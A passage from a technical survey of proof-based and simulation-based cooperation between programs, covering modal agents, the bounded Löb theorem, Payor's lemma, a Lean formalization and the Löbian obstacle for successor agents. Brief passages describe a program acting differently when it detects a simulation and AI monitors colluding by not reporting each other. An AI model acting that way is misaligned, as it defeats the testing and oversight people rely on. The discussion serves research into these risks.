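3. Stop when two successive worlds agree on every □ sentence. Nothing changes after that, and the actions at this point are the agents' real ones.

The procedure always stops, because a □ sentence that becomes false stays false and the formulas contain only finitely many □ sentences. The low-numbered worlds describe situations in which S, or S with some added consistency axioms, proves a contradiction. S proves one of these sentences if it is true at every world, and S+1 proves it if it is true at every world from 1 onwards.

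The table shows how this works for PrudentBot against FairBot and in some related matches. Each row gives the action of the agent named first. The "weakened" PrudentBot uses S instead of S+1 for its DefectBot check.

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C |
| FairBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C |
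| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D |
| Weakened PrudentBot against FairBot | C | D | D |
| FairBot against weakened PrudentBot | C | C | D |

At world 0, every boxed formula is true, so FairBot cooperates even with DefectBot. At world 1, FairBot defects against DefectBot because "DefectBot cooperates" is false at world 0.

PrudentBot's DefectBot check amounts to □(if S is consistent, then FairBot defects against DefectBot). The sentence in parentheses is true at world 0 because □⊥ holds there, which makes "S is consistent" false. It is also true at world 1, where FairBot defects against DefectBot. The check succeeds at every world, so PrudentBot and FairBot keep cooperating.

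The weakened PrudentBot needs FairBot to defect against DefectBot at every world, including world 0. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, so the check fails from world 1 onwards, and by world 2 both agents defect. S cannot rule out world 0, because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that checked the results in this way. Critch and colleagues describe the program as efficient enough to run tournaments between dozens of agents.

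Even unlimited modal agents miss some chances to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues define WaitFairBot_K, which defects at worlds 0 to K, where it is indistinguishable from DefectBot, and behaves like FairBot after that. They state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough.

### The price of proving that a search fails

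S+1 proves in only a few lines that FairBot defects against DefectBot. S proves that DefectBot defects, so if S also proved that DefectBot cooperates, S would be inconsistent, which the extra axiom of S+1 rules out.

FairBot_k defects against DefectBot too, for every k. A proof of this in S must show that S has no proof of at most k characters that DefectBot cooperates. There are finitely many texts of up to k characters, so a proof can check each one, but its length is then exponential in k. The bounded Löb theorem doesn't help, because it applies when a program brings about an outcome by finding a proof of it, and a program cannot make its own search fail by proving that it fails.

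Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that proving that a search fails can require a proof longer than the search's own limit. AntiBot searches for a proof in S, at most k characters long, that AntiBot defects against AntiBot. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and S would have proved something false, which is impossible if S is sound. So the search fails and AntiBot defects. The statement that AntiBot defects against itself is therefore true, but it has no proof in S of at most k characters.

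AntiBot is contrived, but the same difficulty arises with harmless opponents. Duclaux and colleagues define CupodTrollBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent's code is exactly that of CUPOD_k, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DUPOC, this search always fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. But DUPOC cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that CupodTrollBot's search through proofs of up to k characters fails. Nobody knows whether such a proof exists.

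These questions depend on the finitistic consistency statement for k, which says that S has no proof of a contradiction of at most k characters. Friedman and Pudlák showed that the shortest proof of this statement in S has at least k^ε characters, for some ε > 0. Duclaux and colleagues say it is an open question whether about k characters are enough in their system, and call this the bounded consistency problem. They determined the outcomes of 69 of the 78 possible pairings of twelve programs, including each program with itself, and showed that the other nine depend on this problem.

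### A bounded PrudentBot and its second search limit

Critch and colleagues asked in 2022 whether a bounded version of PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues wrote one that runs both its searches in S with the same limit k. The table gives some of its results for large k, with PrudentBot's action first. The two columns differ in whether S can prove, within k characters, that the relevant searches fail.

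| Opponent | Proof doesn't fit | Proof fits |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D |
| TitForTatBot | D, D | D, D |
| DUPOC | D, D | C, C |
| CIMCIC | D, D | C, C |
| A copy of itself | D, D | C, C |

A bounded PrudentBot exists, but nobody knows whether it does what PrudentBot was designed to do. If the proof doesn't fit within its search limit, it exploits CooperateBot but fails to cooperate with DUPOC, the bounded FairBot. In both columns, exploiting CooperateBot also makes TitForTatBot defect against PrudentBot, because TitForTatBot runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result. DUPOC and TitForTatBot cooperate with each other.

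The two limits can differ, though. Suppose the cooperation search has limit k and the DefectBot check has a larger limit K. No published result covers this version, but the following argument suggests that it cooperates with FairBot_k.

1. K must be at least the length of the shortest proof that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot. This is roughly the length of the shortest proof of the consistency statement for k. An exhaustive check provides one proof, so some K is large enough, though this guarantees only an exponential limit.
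2. FairBot_k has to prove within k characters that PrudentBot cooperates, which includes proving that PrudentBot's long check succeeds. It doesn't have to write out the long proof. S can reason that either FairBot_k defects against DefectBot, in which case the exhaustive proof exists, or S has a short proof of something false, from which a few more lines prove anything. Either way, the check finds a proof. This reasoning works for all k at once, so for a particular k it costs a fixed number of characters plus a multiple of lg k.
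3. The rest of the argument is the same as for two copies of FairBot_k. A short proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so the bounded Löb theorem applies and they cooperate for large k.

Only PrudentBot therefore has to do the extra search. The same K also works against a copy of PrudentBot, because the copy defects against DefectBot as soon as its cooperation search, with limit k, fails. But PrudentBot doesn't cooperate with an opponent if proving that the opponent defects against DefectBot takes more than K characters. A FairBot with a large enough search limit is such an opponent, so it and PrudentBot defect against each other.

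Another option is to let PrudentBot's check use the stronger theory, S+1. Duclaux and colleagues' programs all search in S, which is why they write that with budgets there is no stronger system to move to, "only a larger budget". In S+1, the consistency axiom covers every k at once, and a limit of a fixed length plus a multiple of lg k should be enough. This too is an inference. Using S+1 replaces a long search with trust in one more axiom. If that axiom were false, PrudentBot might cooperate with CooperateBot by mistake, but it would still be safe from defectors as long as the cooperation search in S is sound.

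### Matches that Critch, Dennis and Russell left open

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects against CUPOD and that CUPOD cooperates. They pointed out that the two programs are not exact mirror images, because swapping C and D in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker. If the symmetry were exact, one could argue that the programs must take opposite actions. The conjecture would then follow, because DUPOC never cooperates with a defector.

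Duclaux and colleagues made the symmetry exact by choosing a suitable proof system. Its language has one symbol for cooperation and one for defection, and an axiom states that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Swapping the symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. This means DUPOC's search succeeds exactly when CUPOD's does, so the two take opposite actions and the conjecture holds for every k. Both searches fail, even though the statement each program tries to prove is true. The result is specific to this system, and one without an exact symmetry would need another argument.

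DUPOC against DIMCID is also settled. DIMCID stands for "Defect If My Cooperation Implies Defection from the opponent". It searches for a proof of that conditional, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues thought it would cooperate with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large k it defects against every program:

1. Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "the opponent defects". The conditional "if not p, then q" is equivalent to "p or q".
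2. A short proof of p becomes a proof of "p or q" with a few more lines. DIMCID finds it and defects, which makes p true.
3. By the bounded Löb theorem, p is therefore provable for large k, whatever the opponent does.

DUPOC never finds a proof that DIMCID cooperates, so both defect. CIMCIC avoids this problem by cooperating if it proves that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Acting on that proof makes the "if" part of the conditional true, so the opponent must cooperate. DIMCID, by contrast, makes the "if" part of its own conditional false when it acts on its proof, so that conditional holds whatever the opponent does.

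CUPOD against CIMCIC remains open. Critch and colleagues ruled out the outcome in which CUPOD defects and CIMCIC cooperates, because CUPOD never exploits an opponent. Duclaux and colleagues connected the other three outcomes to the two searches:

- If CIMCIC finds its proof, both cooperate.
- If CIMCIC finds nothing but CUPOD proves that CIMCIC defects, both defect.
- If neither finds a proof, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

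With unlimited search, the Kripke procedure settles the match by world 2, with CUPOD cooperating and CIMCIC defecting. The bounded match is harder because S cannot prove its full consistency but can prove that it is consistent up to any given proof length, and such a proof may fit within the limit. If either bounded search succeeded, S would have a proof, about k characters long, that no proof of up to about k characters leads to a contradiction. Showing that either search succeeds would therefore settle the bounded consistency problem.

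Critch and colleagues also asked for a bounded provability logic that would track the proof length needed at each □. The Kripke program could then calculate how large a search limit each agent needs. Duclaux and colleagues supply one part of this by giving a polynomial bound, of degree 16, on the resources needed to check a proof in their system. But a general logic would also have to track the resources used by failed searches, and even Levine's question about the length overhead of Löb's theorem is still open.

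Games with more than two actions raise the same issue. Critch and colleagues describe CDEBot, an agent for a Prisoner's Dilemma with a third, even more harmful action called "encroach". It aims for mutual cooperation, then for mutual defection if that fails, and encroaches as a last resort. Its search for a proof of mutual defection has to depend on the failure of its search for a proof of mutual cooperation, and Critch and colleagues don't see how to apply the bounded Löb theorem when one search depends on another's failure.

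### Payor's lemma

In 2023, the online post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* presented a simpler route to cooperation, based on a lemma by James Payor:

Payor's lemma: if S proves □(□x → x) → x, then S proves x.

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains it by letting x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x says that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. The assumption is that the group cooperates once it has verified its own trustworthiness. The proof has six steps, and uses facts (a) and (b) about provability from the proof of Löb's theorem:

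1. S proves x → (□x → x), because this is a tautology.
2. By (a) and (b), S proves □x → □(□x → x).
3. By assumption, S proves □(□x → x) → x.
4. From steps 2 and 3, S proves □x → x.
5. By (a), S proves □(□x → x).
6. From steps 3 and 5, S proves x.

Löb's theorem could finish the proof at step 4, so the lemma establishes nothing that Löb's theorem couldn't. But the lemma's own proof is simpler, because it needs neither a self-referring sentence ψ nor fact (c), that S proves □A → □□A. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the lemma therefore holds even in K, the weakest of the standard modal logics. By the original post's count, proving group cooperation takes about six lines with the lemma, compared with about 18 if one first proves Löb's theorem.

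The post applies the lemma to three agents that may use different proof systems. Each agent cooperates if its own system proves the following: if all three systems prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates. By the lemma, all three cooperate.

For two players, a comment on the post describes an agent that cooperates exactly when □(□A → B), where A is "this agent cooperates" and B is "the opponent cooperates". This agent is equivalent to FairBot, because it cooperates exactly when S proves that its opponent does. If S proves B, then it proves □A → B, so the agent cooperates. Conversely, if the agent cooperates, then by (c) S proves that it does, and combining this with □A → B gives a proof of B.

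Bounded agents can lose this safety, again because of failed searches. Suppose an agent cooperates if it finds a proof of at most m characters that □_n A → B. This conditional is true whenever A has no proof of at most n characters. When A has no such proof, S can prove that by exhaustive checking, although a consistent S could never prove that A has no proof of any length. So if m is large enough compared with n, the agent finds a proof of the conditional and cooperates even with DefectBot.

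In the comments, Payor proposes a bot that avoids this by searching through increasing proof lengths. For each length i up to a limit k, it looks for a proof, at most i characters long, of the sentence □_{i+C} A → B, where C is a constant. It cooperates as soon as it finds one. The idea is that once the bot has found a proof of length i, a proof in S that the bot cooperates needs only C more characters. □_{i+C} A is then true, so the opponent cooperates.

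An inner limit of i + C may be too small. Under the assumptions of the bounded Löb theorem, the work of checking a proof is a multiple of its length, so the inner limit would have to be a multiple of i.

Payor claims, without proof, that two of these bots cooperate if both their limits are large enough and otherwise both defect, and that the bot can cooperate with FairBot_n. The reasoning for the second claim seems straightforward. FairBot_n's code directly implies that FairBot_n cooperates if A has a proof of at most n characters. For large n, the bot therefore finds a short proof of its conditional and cooperates. FairBot_n can then confirm this by checking that proof, and cooperates too. Neither program has to reason in a circle, so this argument doesn't need the bounded Löb theorem.

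A follow-up post, *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, gives five related designs. All of them use proofs of any size, and the post names proof limits as the next step. In the comments on the original post, Critch suggests a bounded form of the lemma but doesn't work out the lengths. In this version, if there is a short proof that x is equivalent to "there is a long proof that a short proof of x would make x true", then x should have a proof of medium length. An agent built on this pattern could cooperate with DefectBot if its long limit were too much larger than its short one.

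## Cooperation by simulation and by machine-checked proof

FairBot_k predicts its opponent by searching for a proof, but a program can also predict its opponent by running it. Two programs that run each other normally never finish, because each simulation starts another, but adding a little randomness lets them finish.

### A FairBot that simulates its opponent

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is a small fixed probability such as 0.01. The program has two instructions:

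1. With probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against ε-grounded FairBot and copy its action.

When two copies play, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. Each program in this chain has probability ε of cooperating outright, which ends the chain. The probability that the chain has more than n programs is (1 − ε)^n, which approaches zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. Its average length, counting the first program, is 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, the average is 100 programs, and the chance of more than 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000.

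The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that ran it copies this action, and so on back to the start. Two copies therefore always cooperate, and ε affects only how long they take. Probabilistic DUPOC sometimes defects against its own copy.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action. The chain of simulations takes the place of the earlier rounds. Oesterheld uses the same method to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for one-shot games, and proves that the programs inherit properties of the strategies.

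### Why defecting does not pay

DefectBot receives 3 from ε-grounded FairBot with probability ε and 1 otherwise. Its average payoff is 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε, which is below the cooperative payoff of 2 if ε is less than one half.

Cooperating only some of the time doesn't help either. If a program cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot with probability p, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. A player here gets 1, plus 2 if the opponent cooperates, minus 1 if the player does, so the program's average payoff is 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p. When ε is below one half, this is highest at p = 1, where it equals 2. So two copies of ε-grounded FairBot form a program equilibrium. The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a version of the game in which the limit is two thirds.

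This calculation assumes that a program behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real game. In the mathematical model it has to, because it receives the same input in both. A real program might find a clue that it is in a simulation, cooperate there and defect in the game. Duclaux and colleagues similarly argue that testing a program without seeing its code deters cheating only if the program can't distinguish the tests from the real interaction.

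### What simulation gives up

FairBot never cooperates with a defector, but ε-grounded FairBot does so with probability ε, so its average payoff against DefectBot is 1 − ε instead of 1. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 makes such cooperation ten times rarer but also makes the average chain of simulations ten times longer. Setting ε to zero would remove the risk, but then two copies would never finish simulating each other.

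In return, the program is easy to write and run. The online post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives it in a few lines of Python and mentions its potentially long running times as a drawback. An ordinary computer can easily handle a hundred nested calls, although a slow opponent makes each simulation slow. Simulation also works when the opponent's code is hard to understand. It may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, but ε-grounded FairBot only has to run it.

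Critch and colleagues dispute Oesterheld's argument that simulation is more efficient than proof. They think a proof search could be faster if it first tried statements that would shorten the reasoning about reasoning, since one such proof can replace a long chain of simulations. This is plausible when the programmers of both programs know roughly what the proof looks like. For other pairs, someone first has to find the proof, whereas simulation needs no preparation.

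### Simulation and proof cooperate with each other

Oesterheld proves that the two kinds of FairBot cooperate with each other, even if some programmers choose simulation and others choose proof. Let A be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot" and B the sentence "ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. By FairBot's rule, S proves □B → A.
2. ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so S proves A → B.
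3. Together these give □B → B, so by Löb's theorem S proves B.
4. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, and ε-grounded FairBot therefore cooperates too.

S has to reason about a randomized program here, so Oesterheld gives the program an infinite string of random bits as an extra input. If ε is 1/2^n, the program cooperates outright when the first n bits are all zero. The proof needs only two cases, strings that begin with n zeros and strings that don't.

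Oesterheld assumes unlimited proof search and does not analyze the bounded version. But the same argument seems to work for FairBot_k, with "ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot_k" as the self-fulfilling sentence in the bounded Löb theorem. The two agents would then cooperate for large k, but slowly, because ε-grounded FairBot usually runs FairBot_k's entire proof search to copy the result.

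CIMCIC, which looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies the opponent's, has an easier task. That implication follows directly from the code of ε-grounded FairBot, which never defects against a program that cooperates with it. The proof needs no version of Löb's theorem, so a fairly small search limit should be enough.

PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with ε-grounded FairBot, because it requires proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, the two programs cooperate. Otherwise PrudentBot defects, and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates only with probability ε.

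PrudentBot doesn't need the stronger theory S+1 to check that ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot. ε-grounded FairBot runs DefectBot and copies its move, and S can verify this from the code without proving that a proof search fails. When its opponent is a program that simulates, a bounded PrudentBot therefore avoids its main difficulty.

Any two of these four programs, including two copies of the same program, form a program equilibrium in which both cooperate, as long as ε and θ are within their limits. CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of them.

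### More players and other games

The simple simulation method fails with three players. If each program runs both of the others with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. That average is more than one when ε is below one half, so the simulations can multiply forever. With ε = 0.1, the process ends with probability 1/9.

A program could instead choose one opponent at random and simulate only that one. But if that opponent defects, the program can't determine which player to punish, because the opponent may have defected first or may have been punishing the third player.

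Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve both problems by fixing the depth of the simulations in advance. Each program works as follows:

1. Read a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and count how many come before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, choose an action without simulating anyone.
3. Otherwise, run every player's program at each earlier step, from 0 to T − 1. To put a program at an earlier step, remove numbers from the start of the sequence it receives.
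4. Choose an action based on the resulting history, as a player would after T rounds of a repeated game.

The simulations can nest at most T deep, so programs of this kind finish with probability 1, but their average running time can be infinite. When two players both use this method with the same ε, a program at step T leads to 3^T program runs in total, or 59,049 for T = 10. The number of runs triples with each step, while the probability of reaching another step falls only by the factor 1 − ε, so the average is infinite for small ε. But most of the runs are duplicates. With T = 10 there are only 20 different simulations, two at each earlier step. Cooper and colleagues prove that if the programs store and reuse results, the average time is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε, provided that choosing an action from the history is itself fast.

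Tennenholtz showed which payoffs program equilibria can sustain if programs can compare their texts. Each player must receive at least the payoff that the others could limit that player to, and some combination of independent strategies must produce the payoffs. Such results are called folk theorems. Cooper and colleagues prove a similar theorem for their programs if all of them read the same random sequence. Their theorem requires each player to receive strictly more than this minimum.

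Simulation sustains fewer outcomes without shared randomness. Cooper and colleagues give an example with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates each hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does. The threat that the other two will hire lawyers should therefore deter a pirate from defecting.

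A pirate can weaken this threat by defecting with probability 3/4, based on a random number that stays the same throughout any one opponent's simulations. Each opponent then sees either a pirate who always defects or one who always cooperates. Because the two opponents use separate random sequences, often only one of them sees the defection, and a single lawyer has no effect. The pirate gets more than 10.6 pieces on average, whether the opponents punish by hiring lawyers or by defecting, so cooperation isn't an equilibrium for these programs.

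Cooper and colleagues also prove that no simulation-based programs can achieve everything in Tennenholtz's theorem without shared randomness. Exactly what they can achieve without it is an open question. Shared randomness is unnecessary in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here.

### What Duclaux and colleagues formalized

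Proof-based cooperation is harder to run, but its theorems are now easier to trust. Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theorems in Lean 4, a programming language for mathematics whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. Earlier in 2026, A. M. Berns had formalized the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues in Lean with unlimited proof search, whereas Duclaux and colleagues include the limits on proof length.

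Their Lean code defines the proof system S, proof length (measured in symbols), a small language for writing programs, and the rules for running them. A program in this language can return a fixed action, simulate its opponent against a test program, or search for a proof of limited length. The twelve programs they study are all deterministic, so ε-grounded FairBot isn't among them.

The formalization has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and main statements, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Readers don't need to trust these agents, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof. A theorem could still be about the wrong thing if a definition were wrong, so the researchers list the ten definitions that every result depends on.

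| Part of the work | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|
| Proof system, programs, and the bounded Löb theorem with one assumption left to prove | 23,000 |
| Proof of that assumption | 96,000 |
| Outcomes for pairs of programs | 20,000 |
| Programs with partial information | 14,000 |
| Reading guide and checks | 6,000 |

The assumption that took 96,000 lines concerns how much work it takes S to check its own proofs. Critch and colleagues assumed that this work grows linearly. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove their polynomial bound of degree 16, and show that the bound is also provable in S.

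The weaker bound suffices because the Löb argument can work with very short proofs. Its self-referring sentence ψ(k) uses a length limit g(k) that only has to grow faster than every multiple of lg k. If g(k) is (lg k)², checking a proof of that length takes about (lg k)^32 characters. This is enormous for small k, but k eventually exceeds it because k grows faster than every power of lg k.

However, the bound would give a useless estimate of the threshold. In the earlier example with invented constants, two copies of FairBot_k were guaranteed to cooperate once k reached about 130,000. If checking a proof of n characters took n^16 characters and the other constants stayed the same, the guarantee would start only at a k above 10^72. Checking may take far fewer characters than that, since the bound only had to be good enough to prove the theorem.

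### Machine-checked outcomes for pairs of programs

Levine describes an "automated pipeline" that writes cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. The process is only partly automatic:

1. A template states the claim: the two programs, their actions, and whether the result holds for every k or only for every large enough k.
2. A researcher, or an agent built on Claude models, writes a proof of the claim in Lean.
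3. The kernel accepts or rejects the proof. In the case of an agent, this gives it feedback for another attempt.
4. A separate check confirms that every pair has either a proved outcome or an explicit statement of what its outcome depends on.

FairBot_k searches for a short enough proof in S. Lean checks a separate proof that such a proof exists, often without anyone writing the shorter proof down. For instance, the sentence "for every k, CooperateBot cooperates with FairBot_k" holds in every model of S. By Gödel's completeness theorem, S therefore proves it, in some fixed number of symbols N. Applying the sentence to a particular k adds only the symbols needed to write k, so FairBot_k finds a proof once k is large enough. This argument doesn't give a value for N, so it doesn't show how large k must be.

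Both programs cooperate in 32 of the 69 pairs that the formalization settles. Duclaux and colleagues don't report how many attempts the agents made or how many proofs people wrote by hand, so the number of settled pairs doesn't measure how good the agents are at this task.

Each of the nine unsettled pairs includes FairBot_k or CIMCIC. Lean has checked the outcome for these pairs both when the required proof about a failed search fits within the limit and when it doesn't. These pairs depend on the bounded consistency problem, so a better proof-writing agent couldn't settle them without new mathematics.

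Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight of the programs, in which programs with higher payoffs become more common. When they assumed, for the unsettled outcomes, that the required proofs don't fit within the search bound, all 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation, and FairBot_k survived in every one. Under the opposite assumption, about 96% ended in full cooperation. The payoffs ignore the computation needed to search for proofs, which would count heavily against FairBot_k.

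In further experiments, programs had only partial information about their opponents. More information generally made more cooperation possible and led simulated populations to cooperate more. Duclaux and colleagues connect this with the risk of collusion between AI systems assigned to check each other's work. In that setting, mutual cooperation means that neither system reports the other, so limiting what they can learn about each other may be a useful safeguard. The experiments used small programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the researchers expect the same effect in large language models but have not tested it.

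### Running two FairBots on an ordinary computer

In 2022, Critch and colleagues posed the challenge of building FairBot_k in an existing proof assistant and finding out whether two copies can halt and cooperate on a retail computer. They also asked how much the two implementations could differ.

Duclaux and colleagues prove in Lean that two copies cooperate for large enough k, but they don't answer either question. They don't run the searches, which they call computationally impractical, and they don't give a value of k that is large enough or the proof in S that the programs would have to find.

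Writing out that proof and having both programs try it first could meet the challenge, since checking a given proof is fast. But the proof has to include an argument, made within S, that S can check proofs with bounded resources. This argument took 96,000 lines in Lean, so the full text in the basic symbols of arithmetic would probably be very long. A system designed to make such checking easy might need far less text. Levine proposes starting with a weak proof system and two specific agents, which would be a smaller first test.

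ε-grounded FairBot already runs on an ordinary computer and cooperates with its copy, but it doesn't meet the challenge, because it searches for no proofs. It is the better choice today for someone who wants a working program and can accept a small risk of exploitation.

Some recent work on language-model agents still relies on the version of Löb's theorem that puts no limit on proof length. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses FairBot and Löb's theorem to explain how agents that read each other's code can cooperate. It calls formal verification impractical because no program can decide such questions for all programs. FairBot_k doesn't need to decide them all, since it defects when its search finds no proof. The paper also takes Löb's theorem to establish a folk theorem for program games, whereas Oesterheld notes that none of the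 robust approaches is enough to prove Tennenholtz's theorem for games with any number of players.

Their own method replaces the proof with a language model, which reads the opponent's code and writes a program in response. The model then revises the program using errors and payoffs from test games. The agents quickly found the best outcome in three simple coordination games, but their results were unstable in a harder task, collecting food on a grid. The agents share the same goal in all of these tasks, so the experiments don't test whether an agent can resist exploitation. FairBot's guarantee doesn't apply to these agents, because it depends on a sound proof, and a language model can misread code.

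## Whether a bounded agent can trust its own proofs

FairBot_k never cooperates with a defector if S is sound. People can judge from outside S whether it is sound, but S can't prove its own soundness. This matters when one agent builds another that also acts on proofs in S, because the builder can use only S to show that acting on those proofs is safe.

### Approving a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. In a simple version, an agent takes an action only if S proves that the action is safe. The agent can build a successor that follows the same rule, such as a faster copy of itself. If agents can approve successors with the same design as themselves, the design "tiles", meaning that it repeats over time like tiles across a floor.

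To check in advance every action the successor will ever take, the builder would have to do all the successor's thinking itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore wanted the builder to approve the successor without predicting its particular actions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) discusses this requirement as the "Vingean Principle".

The builder might reason as follows:

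1. From the successor's code, S proves that if the successor takes an action b, then □(b is safe).
2. The builder needs a proof that if the successor takes b, then b is safe.
3. To get from step 1 to step 2, S has to prove □(b is safe) → b is safe, for every b.

By Löb's theorem, S proves the formula in step 3 for a particular b only if it already proves that b is safe, so the builder again has to check every action. If S proved the formula for all b together, it would also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. If S proved the general rule "whatever S proves is true", Löb's theorem would apply to every sentence, and S would prove all of them.

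The obstacle arises even when the successor is an exact copy of its builder. It also arises when an agent relies on its own earlier proofs. If an agent proves a result today and keeps only a note that it found a proof, it will need the same formula tomorrow to infer the result from the note.

### Trust with a limit on proof length

Now suppose the successor searches only for proofs of at most n characters. The builder needs □_n(b is safe) → b is safe, and S can prove this for any given n and b. If "b is safe" has a proof of at most n characters, S proves that b is safe. If it has no such proof, S can prove that none exists by checking every string of at most n characters. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because it concerns proofs of any length.

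This still handles only one action at a time. Con(n), the finitistic consistency statement for proofs of at most n characters, covers all actions at once. Suppose "b is safe" means that a simulation of b's effects over a fixed period contains no accident.

1. If b is unsafe, S can prove this by writing out the simulation. Suppose that takes at most r characters for every action available to the successor.
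2. If S also had a proof of at most n characters that b is safe, the two proofs together would give a contradiction of about n + r characters.
3. So if Con(n + r) holds, with a little room for connecting lines, every action that the successor proves safe is safe.

S can carry out this reasoning for all b at once, so a single proof of Con(n + r) lets the builder approve the successor without knowing what it will do.

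S can prove Con(n) for each particular n, at worst by exhaustive checking, but it can't prove that Con(n) holds for all n, because that is the full consistency of S. A builder can therefore trust a successor with a stated search limit, but it can't adopt the general rule that successors using S are trustworthy.

A builder cannot avoid the long proofs by showing only that they exist. S can prove in a few lines that, for every n, Con(n) has a proof, by the same reasoning that let FairBot_k verify PrudentBot's long check. But the builder would still have to infer Con(n) from the fact that Con(n) has a proof, and Löb's theorem blocks that step.

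### The price of a consistency proof

Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) reviews how much shorter proofs in S can be than an exhaustive check, which has exponential length. Harvey Friedman proved a lower bound in 1979 and asked whether proofs of polynomial length exist. Pudlák later showed that they do for many theories.

| Length of the shortest proof of Con(n) in S | Conditions on S |
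|---|---|
| At least n^ε, for some ε > 0 | S is consistent, includes a certain weak arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can recognize in polynomial time |
| At least a multiple of n/(log n)² | S also has a rule for naming objects |
| At most polynomial in n | S has finitely many axioms and can code finite sequences, or is Peano Arithmetic or standard set theory |
| At most a multiple of n | S has finitely many axioms, can code finite sequences, and has the naming rule |

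Under the naming rule, once a proof has shown that something fits a description, later steps can refer to it as c instead of repeating the description. This shortens proofs in much the same way as the abbreviations in Critch's proof system.

Friedman's lower bound comes from a finite version of Gödel's argument. Let δ(n) be the sentence "this sentence has no proof of at most n characters".

1. If δ(n) had a proof that short, S could check the proof and conclude that δ(n) is false. S would then contain a contradiction, whose length m is roughly the cost of checking n characters.
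2. S can follow this reasoning, so it has a short proof that Con(m) implies δ(n).
3. If S is consistent, δ(n) is true and every proof of it has more than n characters.
4. A proof of Con(m) therefore needs nearly n characters or more, since otherwise it would give too short a proof of δ(n).

If checking a proof of n characters takes about n^d characters, m is about n^d, and the proof of Con(m) has at least about m^(1/d) characters. Checking proofs in fewer characters therefore gives a higher lower bound. Duclaux and colleagues proved a polynomial bound of degree 16 for their system, so this argument guarantees an exponent of only about 1/16 there.

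The proof of the upper bound adapts the usual argument for a theory's consistency, which is that its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, so no proof can reach a contradiction. S can't use this argument for all its sentences, because Alfred Tarski's theorem of 1936 implies that a consistent S can't define truth for its whole language. But a proof of at most n characters contains only formulas of limited complexity, and S can define truth for those. Pudlák estimated the length of these partial definitions and of the proofs that use them.

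The condition on the axioms matters because Pudlák shows that, if a standard conjecture in the field is true, some theories with infinitely many axioms have no polynomial-length proofs of their own finite consistency. His construction adds infinitely many axioms, each stating that one particular text is not a proof of a contradiction in a much stronger theory. Each axiom is easy to verify, but showing that all of them are true is as hard as checking that the stronger theory is consistent.

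*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) uses an imaginary skeptic, Ulphia, to show when such proofs are useful. She doubts that "Peano Arithmetic is consistent" means anything but accepts claims about proofs of limited length. A proof of Con(n) in a system she trusts, with n near the limit of what anyone could write, would persuade her that searching for a contradiction is pointless. If the proof had to be much longer than n, it would rule out only contradictions much shorter than itself, and she might keep looking. Pudlák and others conjecture that the proof does have to be that long when the system she trusts is weak enough compared with Peano Arithmetic.

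### Agreement with the bounded Löb theorem

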